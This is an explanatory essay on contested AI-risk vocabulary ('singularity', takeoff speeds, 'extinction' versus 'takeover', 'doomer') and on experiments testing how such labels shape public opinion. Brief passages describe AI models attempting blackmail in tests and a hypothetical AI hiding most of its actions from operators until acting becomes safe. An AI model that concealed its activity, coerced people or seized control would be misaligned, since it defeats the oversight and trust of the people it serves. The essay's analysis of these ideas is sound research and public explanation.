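Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the effects of advanced AI, complained that people were mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
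| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything after that point | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The process runs away and quickly reaches superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

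The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace that curve.

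None of the three core claims requires the other two. Technology could keep accelerating for another century through human engineering without anyone building a mind better than ours. Vinge thought this would give us a glut of technical riches that we never properly absorbed. Alternatively, after decades of slow progress, engineers might build one machine that is smarter than any person but cannot improve its own design. The future would then be very strange, even without accelerating progress or an intelligence explosion.

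An intelligence explosion could also begin in a stagnant period. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". If so, one good idea might set off the explosion after years of little progress. The result need not be unpredictable, either. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim by saying that you must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. That's true of the moves, but a beginner who can't predict them can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

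Good's argument has a gap where he wrote "unquestionably", because each machine can design a better one without ability growing indefinitely. For example, a machine with an ability of 100 might design one with 110, which designs one with 115, which designs one with 117.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine is better than its designer, but none ever reaches 120. Yudkowsky's strong claim, which compares the process to nuclear fission, supplies the missing condition that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.5, all the improvements add up to twice the first one, and if it is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. If it is 1.1, the total has only a physical limit, and the fiftieth round of improvements after the first is about 117 times as large as the first.

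This still leaves open how long a round takes. Fifty rounds take about a year at one a week, but 250 years at one every five years. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the idea further for this sort of reason. AI might improve only its own software, the technology in chips as well, or also the whole process of making chips, which is a "full-stack" explosion. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so a software explosion and a full-stack one could go at very different speeds. People who agree that there will be an intelligence explosion may still mean very different things by it.

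Bundling also makes it hard to know what a skeptic has rejected. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, considered worries about the long-term future of AI. It reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). Someone could reasonably doubt Good's chain of machines and still expect people to lose control of ordinary AI systems they had come to depend on. We can't tell from the panel's summary whether its members considered that combination, or which sense of "singularity" they doubted.

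Yudkowsky found a fourth meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism", even more annoying than the mixing of the other three. It is the idea that some "unspecified huge nerd thing" is going to happen, and it has no premises to check.

### Keeping the word, dropping it and taking it up again

Chalmers kept the word and cut it down to one meaning. In the announcement of a 2010 lecture, Chalmers treated the singularity and Good's intelligence explosion as the same thing, a rapid transition from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence. His argument has three premises, which *The Singularity*, a set of argument maps based on his paper, lists by name:

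1. Equivalence: before long, there will be AI at human level.
2. Extension: if there is AI at human level, then soon afterwards there will be AI above it.
3. Amplification: if there is AI above human level, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents it. Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise, one based on the prospect of simulating a brain and the other on evolution having already produced human intelligence. His timescale is loose. In *The singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) restated the conclusion as a claim that there will be superintelligent systems "within centuries" unless certain defeating conditions obtain.

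The argument does not require technology in general to accelerate or the future to be unknowable. Critics can also say exactly which premise they reject. Someone who expects the 100, 110, 115 pattern accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, while someone who thinks machines cannot think rejects the first. But a reader who met "singularity" in Kurzweil or Vinge would have to set aside most of what they learned about the term there.

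Bostrom gave up the word "singularity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* because, he explained, people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up techno-utopian overtones, most of which had nothing to do with his argument. He lost little by leaving it out. In a long, critical review, Goertzel (2015) sums up the book as arguing that advanced AI may be a major existential risk and needs heavy regulation, and neither point depends on a singularity.

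The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The old name suited it badly because many people associated "singularity" with trends in hardware progress, which the institute considered irrelevant. The new name describes the institute's subject without implying the claims of any of the three schools.

Yet Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, still used the word in the title of a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had started, that life so far felt much less weird than one might have expected, and that the singularity would happen bit by bit. Vinge had imagined a change that threw out all the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Altman's version keeps the acceleration and the idea of AI helping to build better AI, but largely drops the claim that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. A reader who knows only the title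 could think that Altman and Vinge were predicting the same event and differed only in how they felt about it.

### A "slow" takeoff can come first

"Takeoff" seems a more modest term than "singularity", but the adjectives attached to it, such as "slow", cause confusion. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval.

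Even a "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by normal standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year, Christiano's starting point, doubling takes 23 years. In his "fast" alternative, the world goes from 3% to enormous growth without passing through the stages in between.

On hypothetical path A, AI capability rises steadily from 2027 and passes a dangerous threshold in 2031. On hypothetical path B, it barely rises until 2034 and then passes the same threshold within a month.

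| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| The rise begins | 2027 | 2034 |
| AI passes the threshold | 2031 | 2034 |
| Length of the rise | Four years | Under a month |
| Usual name | "Slow" takeoff | "Fast" takeoff |

Trouble comes three years earlier on path A than on path B, so a minister who hears in 2027 that the takeoff will be slow would be wrong to conclude that the matter can wait. Path A does give four years of visible warning, compared with almost none on path B. Which path leaves more useful time depends on how much people can prepare before they have dangerous systems to study.

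Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, made this complaint in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). He had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. He thinks that "slow" in Christiano's sense means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff would probably arrive sooner because people would use each generation of AI to develop the next throughout. In a sharp takeoff, AI does little for AI research until near the end. Arnold worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and plan for a distant problem. He suggested that the confusion began because Christiano, who made the term popular, happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one.

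Forecasters disagree about whether smooth takeoffs come sooner. Christiano's essay said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world "sooner". In commentary published with a conversation between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. He objected that the impact comes earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence itself to arrive later. Another forecaster argues that faster AI progress makes a slow takeoff less likely under Christiano's test, because weaker systems will have too little time to spread through the economy and double it. These positions are all coherent, and the order of the dates in the table could as easily have been reversed, so the adjective alone should not determine which kind of takeoff we expect sooner.

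### What has to be smooth?

Christiano's test has the merit that people can bet on it, but it measures the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and hardly show up in world output until just before it became transformative. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and its output grows smoothly, quadrupling every year, while everything else stays flat. After four years, world output has grown by only about a quarter. The first one-year doubling begins roughly four and a half years in, and the first four-year doubling isn't complete until about year five, so on a strict reading of the test, this is a fast takeoff.

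A takeoff can also count as "fast" by the ratio between the two doublings and still take a long time. Daniel Kokotajlo, checking economic history for AI Impacts, found that growth around the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC, may have sped up without an earlier doubling over 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. By the same four-to-one ratio, that would be a "fast" takeoff lasting some 6,000 years. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more broadly to using economic output as a stand-in for what AI can do.

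Yudkowsky's own scenario is also hard to classify with the test. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly died and machines remade the world. That is a fast takeoff if the machines' activity counts as world output. Otherwise, output collapses and neither doubling happens.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about more than terminology. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse one would come first but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. Chimpanzees, he wrote, have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the environment. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added rather little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. He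 also imagined an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it would be caught, until a small further gain in concealment makes it safe to act, so a gradual rise in ability leads to a sudden change in behavior.

A takeoff may be continuous in the number of technical ideas and discontinuous in Go ratings, economic output or danger to humans. Anyone who calls a takeoff "continuous" or "discontinuous" therefore has to add what they are measuring. That is awkward for terms that Arnold considered accurate but too long for people to stick to.

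Arnold also suggested "smooth" and "sharp", which he had been recommending for years, and "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history. "Soft" may not prevent the misunderstanding that bothered him, because people can draw the same inference from it as from "slow". Yampolskiy's list of common objections to working on AI risk includes the belief that a soft takeoff is more likely "and so we will have Time to Prepare".

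More of the replies to Arnold's post objected than agreed. One reader thought that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all suggest a process steady enough for ordinary people to follow and control, which it might not be. Another said that "smooth" leaves out the most important quantity, the time between AI useful enough to transform the world and AI that is superhuman in general. In that reader's example, the first takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and the second takes 10³⁴. A developer who increases computing power at an even pace could get from one to the other in a year, so the takeoff would be both smooth and short, and it could still be decades away. "Long" and "short" takeoff would describe the duration, but they sound too much like "long" and "short" timelines, the usual terms for how far off advanced AI is. A later reader, who had always taken "fast" to mean the slope of the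 curve, was confused by "faster" in Arnold's title and proposed "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff and "soon" or "late" for its onset.

Arnold ran a poll offering nine pairs of terms, including "fast" and "slow". One commenter told him that he should have picked one pair if he wanted to change the vocabulary. Arnold had been arguing against "slow" since soon after Christiano's essay, but people were still using it. This may be partly because any pair of adjectives is too coarse. In a further reply, a commenter noted that "slow takeoff" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and that people disagree about where a takeoff starts and ends. That commenter prefers to name a starting point and an end point and then estimate the time between them, for example from when senior officials take advanced AI seriously to when AI systems could take over the world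 if they tried.

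## What experiments show about labels and public opinion

An experiment can change only the word for a thing, or it can change what people learn about it. In the first kind, an experimenter might randomly assign readers to two versions of a news story that are identical except that one says "AI takeover" where the other says "loss of control". A clear difference in the readers' answers afterwards must come from the words. In the second kind, half the readers might read that AI may kill everyone and the other half that it may take their jobs. These stories describe different events, so a difference in the answers is little evidence about the effect of the word "extinction".

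Most of the experiments on AI catastrophe compare whole messages. The experiments that isolate words mostly concern other words, such as "thinks" and "robots".

### Changing only the words

Critics of human-like language about AI worry that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead people about what the technology is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such phrases change people's opinions. The researchers edited published articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and recommendation systems (the software that chooses what to show people on Netflix or Amazon), making two versions of each. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

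A fifth set of readings dealt with the dangers of AI. It contained unedited excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report of AI models attempting blackmail in tests. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 900 Americans to the five sets, each seven or eight pages long, and questioned them before and after. They kept the 815 who passed a reading test. The results below are on five-point scales:

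| Readings | People | Change in view of AI's effect on society | Change in confidence in safety testing | Agreement that humans may lose control, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | 2.49 |
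| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | 3.07 |

Human-like wording changed people's view of AI's effect on society by 0.025 points, averaged over the two technologies. The readings on danger had an effect about twenty times as large, lowering that view by half a point compared with the average of the other four groups.

A small difference in a small sample could still hide a real effect, so Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They assumed that any effect of human-like wording would probably be less than half a point. Under that assumption, the answers about society were about eight times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The Bayes factors favored no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For the readings on danger, the answers were about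 147,000 times as probable if the readings changed people's views of AI's effect on society as if they did not.

The test of whether those readings made people more worried about losing control was inconclusive, partly because the questions changed. Before reading, people rated mild statements, such as that humans may become overly reliant on AI. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, as one would expect. Comparing the groups is more informative, since they all started between 3.17 and 3.23. People who read about the dangers of AI ended highest, so the readings probably did raise their concern about control. People who read about recommendation systems ended about 0.4 points below those who read about language models. The subject of an article apparently mattered much more here than whether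 its author wrote that a machine "thinks".

However, Hou and colleagues did not vary the name of any catastrophe. Their readings on danger differed from the other readings in stories, sources and tone, and the half-point effect comes from all these differences combined. They measured opinions right after a single session, and they acknowledge that human-like language might have more effect on people who encounter it every day for years.

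An older survey varied the name of the technology. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans how much they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. The average answer differed by less than a tenth of a point between "AI" and either alternative, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15; tests in Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix C*). But 82% of Americans agreed with the statement about AI and robots and only 6% disagreed, with the rest undecided, so a more alarming word could not have raised agreement much.

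The same survey asked people which of ten applications use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with each group asked about only one term. The term changed how many people chose each application, including Google Search and driverless cars, for all but social robots. People asked about "automation" chose about one more application than people asked about "AI". The public can therefore apply two terms to different things even where changing the term has no visible effect on what people want done.

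The respondents also supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing "AI", by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. High-level machine intelligence is a more capable kind of AI, and people may want less of it, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone.

Langer and colleagues (2022) found in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* that the term used for an automated decision-making system can affect how complex people think it is and how they evaluate it, including how much they trust it. Their two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, used terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program".

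This may be compatible with the result of Hou and colleagues, whose participants read several pages of explanation. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system except its name has to guess the rest from the name. If that explains the difference, the label for an AI catastrophe should matter most in a headline or a one-line survey question, and least in a long article. None of these experiments tested that directly.

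### Names with and without descriptions

Researchers at the organization Rethink Priorities came closer to the vocabulary of catastrophe in three pilot studies of how the public responds to causes and movements associated with effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. One such movement is longtermism, the view that influencing the far future for the better is a key moral priority.

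One study randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. The first saw only terms, the second only descriptions, and the third both. Everyone rated how much they liked each item on a seven-point scale. This design can distinguish a bad name from an unpopular idea. A new name might help if people like the description but dislike the name, but it probably won't if they dislike both.

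"Longtermism" scored badly whether people saw the term, its description or both, so supporters who blame the awkward word would probably gain little by replacing it. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively well liked even without a description, while "existential security" did rather poorly alone and better with one. Most terms scored lower than their descriptions, largely because more people gave a neutral answer when they saw only the name, which suggests that they didn't understand it rather than that they disliked it.

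The researchers gave "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" the same description, which mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. This is a sensible way to test a label, but it hides a difference between the two concepts, since only existential risk requires the harm to be permanent.

A separate study of about 1,200 British adults gave people names together with descriptions:

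| Item | Average liking (out of 7) | Chance that a person rates "AI safety" higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | About 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | About 78% |

Ratings of "AI safety" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" differ negligibly, but both differ greatly from ratings of "longtermism". However, these items describe different activities as well as having different names. Each person also rated several items, which invites comparisons they might never make when they see one term in the news.

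The remaining study tested descriptions of causes, without names, on about 1,400 Americans. Some people read about work to ensure "that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". Others read about work to prevent threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". The more controversial descriptions were generally less popular, but this varied a good deal. For pandemics, people liked the description that mentioned "the destruction of humanity" about as much as the milder one. The researchers suggested that Covid-19 may have made such language about pandemics seem less alarmist.

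Liking a cause is also different from fearing an outcome or believing that it will happen. Someone could think AI is quite likely to cause human extinction and still dislike the people who campaign about it. Another person could approve of AI safety because it sounds unobjectionable.

These preferences were hard to predict. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of the comparisons, and the markets got four wrong. For example, traders expected British respondents to prefer "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction". The researchers had picked comparisons with clear differences, so near-ties don't explain the errors. Anyone who feels sure that a new name for AI catastrophe will appeal to the public should probably test it first.

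### "Global warming", "climate change" and "climate crisis"

Researchers have studied labels in the climate debate for much longer. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global warming" or "climate change"?*, asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, using one term for half of them and the other term for the rest. 68% said that "global warming" was happening and 74% said that "climate change" was. Nearly all of the difference came from Republicans, 44% of whom believed in global warming and 60% in climate change. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% for either term.

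The wording had a large effect, but the experiment changed more than the name. The question about global warming described the world's temperature as "going up", and the question about climate change described it as "changing". Someone who thinks that temperatures fluctuate in both directions can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. Part of the effect may also come from what Republicans had learned to associate with "global warming" over years of political argument, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the different descriptions.

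In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned one of five terms to each of 5,137 Americans. The more alarming terms "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not make people more concerned than the familiar "climate change" and "global warming" did. The researchers recommended keeping the familiar terms.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because most people had heard about climate change for decades before these experiments, and many had firm views that a word could bring to mind. But it gives reason to doubt that a stronger word will automatically produce stronger concern, and to report results separately for different groups, because an average can hide a large effect on some people and none on others. A label such as "extinction" or "takeover" that has little effect today could become divisive if one political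 party adopted it.

### Messages that might make people act

In opinion surveys, people express a good deal of worry about AI but rather little urgency. Years before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents about 15 global risks, each defined in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* as something that could seriously harm at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents gave "harmful consequences of AI" an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15. They expected only a failure to address climate change to have less impact. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls have said they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment,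 and in another poll people rarely picked it as the top threat to humanity's existence.

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaigning or advocacy organizations, wanted to turn this concern into political pressure. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on the risks of AI. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

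Jobs came first, and children also ranked high. Existential risk got the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six.

The result does not show that people disbelieve warnings about extinction, since someone may believe a warning completely and see no point in writing to a politician about it. It also does not show that existential risk messages have no effect on anybody, because the method only ranks messages against one another and one of them has to come last. A message on existential risk might recruit a small number of very committed people, which an average would hide.

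With three one-sentence messages per theme, a single message can also lower the average for a whole theme. In one message on mental health, an AI "was a good therapist" until it made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore". This message scored so low that the mental health average would have risen to zero without it. A score of zero means that people choose messages as best and worst equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, but a fairer test of existential risk would need many more than three sentences about it.

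They attribute the weak result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with things unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and did not test it on AI. The first explanation also fits their data rather poorly. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death too, and messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The children theme drew much of its emotional force from real suicides, which people in the focus groups kept bringing up.

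The third explanation seems more plausible. A parent can imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot without first accepting a theory about superintelligence. If that accounts for the difference, replacing "extinction" with "omnicide" or "takeover" would not help much, since none of these words connects the outcome to anything in a person's life. Explaining how the outcome could happen might help more, though this experiment did not compare the same outcome with and without such an explanation.

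### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object instead that extinction messages succeed too well and take attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The British House of Lords held that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper adds that wealthy groups in the global North choose which risk counts as most important, while people elsewhere already live with the harms. One of its examples is misinformation in Kenya.

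The 2026 version of the charge concerns institutions more than individual readers' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. On this view, people may care as much as ever about biased software, but the officials who could address it are focused on superintelligence.

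Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out in two premises, so that readers can see where it might fail. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate their proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.

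The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives have long had influence in many industries and have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. Politicians have continued to deal with present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that even if all four effects were real, attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another.

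They do allow for some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up the data they use to train AI, and someone worried about extinction may consider that useless. But they conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development.)

Their evidence shows that present harms still get attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, which is the comparison the charge depends on. The veto, for example, shows both that the politics of catastrophe can fail and that it takes up legislative time, since legislators had to debate and pass the bill before the governor could veto it.

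An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not influence the results.

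Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential risk headlines compared with no headlines. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses, because with 69 of them some would probably look significant by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p |
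|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
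| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Most ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or hardly changed, although they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. People also continued to rate immediate harms above existential risks, both on AI's capability to cause them and on their likelihood.

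The only result that supports the critics is a fall of 0.42 in the expected impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the correction. The third experiment did not reproduce it. The uncorrected p-value in that experiment (0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with those answers.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. The paper's title is rather stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

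Ratings are also an easy test to pass, because people can rate every risk highly. Parliamentary time, front pages and research budgets are limited, so giving more of them to one subject usually leaves less for others. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public just after they had read some headlines, but a legislature or newsroom could drop a subject even if the public remained as worried about it as before. Testing the 2026 version of the charge would require records of what institutions did, such as how many hearings they held on present harms before and after they took up extinction, and an estimate of what they would have done otherwise.

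### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. Prominent AI researchers supported the warning, and "human extinction" appeared in headlines. One of these headlines ran above a more limited remark by Christiano about loss of control.

We can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction" in this case, because people also learned that an insider had given up his job and that famous scientists agreed with him. If he had resigned with a warning about "AI takeover", the story might have caused just as much alarm. Headline counts, search volumes and polls from before and after can't show whether it would have, because no group of readers got the same news with a different term.

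The alarm cannot have influenced the answers to the newest AI Impacts survey, whose median doubled. The survey came out in the same month, and Portfolio's headline linked it to the "rebels" at technology companies, but the researchers had answered the questions 21 months earlier.

A rise in searches for a term does not always reflect growing interest in its subject. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025 alongside a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. They concluded that the increase in searches about extinction was a by-product of that story.

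To isolate the effect of the word, an experimenter could randomly assign people to read versions of one report of Coxon's resignation that differ only in whether he warns of "extinction", "omnicide" or "everyone dying". These terms describe roughly the same outcome, whereas "takeover" would change the claim as well as the name. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point from person to person, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would require roughly 1,600 readers per version, or about 4,700 in total.

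## How labels mark groups and institutions

People who disagreed with Jacob Coxon could have called him a "doomer" whatever word he had used for the end of humanity. People use that label to identify which side someone is on, not to describe an event, and listeners often hear it before they hear the person's reasons. Words such as "safety" and "alignment" can instead put people who want different things on the same side. Governments also use these words in the names of institutes that test AI.

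### "Doomer" and its replacements

The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* lists three meanings of the word. A doomer may think that extinction by AI is plausible enough to be worth preventing, highly probable, or inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. The first meaning covers everyone who sincerely signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The second fits Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Few people in the AI debate hold the third view. Dario Amodei, who runs a company that builds AI and puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, is a doomer in the first sense but not in the second.

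"Doomer" also combines a forecast with a policy position. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might want a worldwide ban because they consider that risk far too high, while someone who puts it at 60% might think a ban hopeless and join an AI company to make its systems a little safer. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has suggested separate terms for positions on whether and when to build AGI, including "AGI variabilists" and "AGI eventualists", but few listeners would guess what either term means.

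In *Some reasons to not say doomer*, the LessWrong writer Ruby recommends plain descriptions, such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom". Ruby thinks their length may be an advantage, because it is "a tax on talking about people" when it would be better to talk about ideas and evidence. Ruby's shorter alternatives are "AI Pessimist" for someone who expects a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks the outcome could be bad enough to worry about.

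One reader replied that "AI pessimist" covers only the first of several beliefs that "doomer" brings to mind, and that people sometimes need to refer to the whole cluster. Another promised to switch as soon as the doomers agreed on a new name and used it themselves. Commenters on *What's in a name?*, another post about the problem, discussed "AI prepper", which suggests someone storing food in a bunker. One of them pointed out that "optimist" doesn't identify a position either. It could describe that commenter, who thinks a treaty against superintelligence is achievable, or someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity and would welcome it.

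An "accelerationist" wants AI development to go faster. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, chose the name themselves, but opponents can still attach views to it that many supporters may not hold. The forum writer Roko argues for clearer terminology in *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, but also associates the recent popularity of e/acc with a wish for the deliberate extermination of humanity and describes the field of AI ethics as tainted by far-left extremism.

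Some names for camps cover people on opposite sides. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who cite the acronym in a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, write that close ties between Peter Thiel, the "tech accelerationist" Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the center of American policymaking. But accelerationists want to speed up the technology that many people with that agenda want to slow down. Brennan's question is reasonable, because if one name covers both groups, readers can't use it to work out which of them got the policies it wanted.

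There is little evidence on whether such names harden anyone's position. Bareis and colleagues describe public controversy about AI as polarized and as a reaction to the "particularly emotional and drastic frame" of existential risk, but they reviewed academic papers and did not measure attitudes. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Those who engaged with the moral questions tended to emphasize either AI's benefits or its risks, but not both. One, whom they call Sergio, found words like "catastrophic" too alarming and said, "I switch off completely."

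This suggests that an alarming term can end a conversation, at least with Sergio. It doesn't show that calling people doomers or accelerationists makes them more extreme, since people who already hold extreme views may attract those names. An experimenter could test this by having one speaker give the same argument to two audiences, telling one that the speaker is a doomer and the other that the speaker is a researcher who thinks extinction is likely.

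### Does "alignment" hold an alliance together?

Over about ten years, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had about thirty conversations, mostly with academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (2023) sorts their answers into 17 meanings, from introspection to the sense of balance. Critch took few notes and reported the conversations from memory. More than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised by them. Nearly everyone valued whatever they called consciousness, so they could agree that conscious beings matter even though they meant different things.

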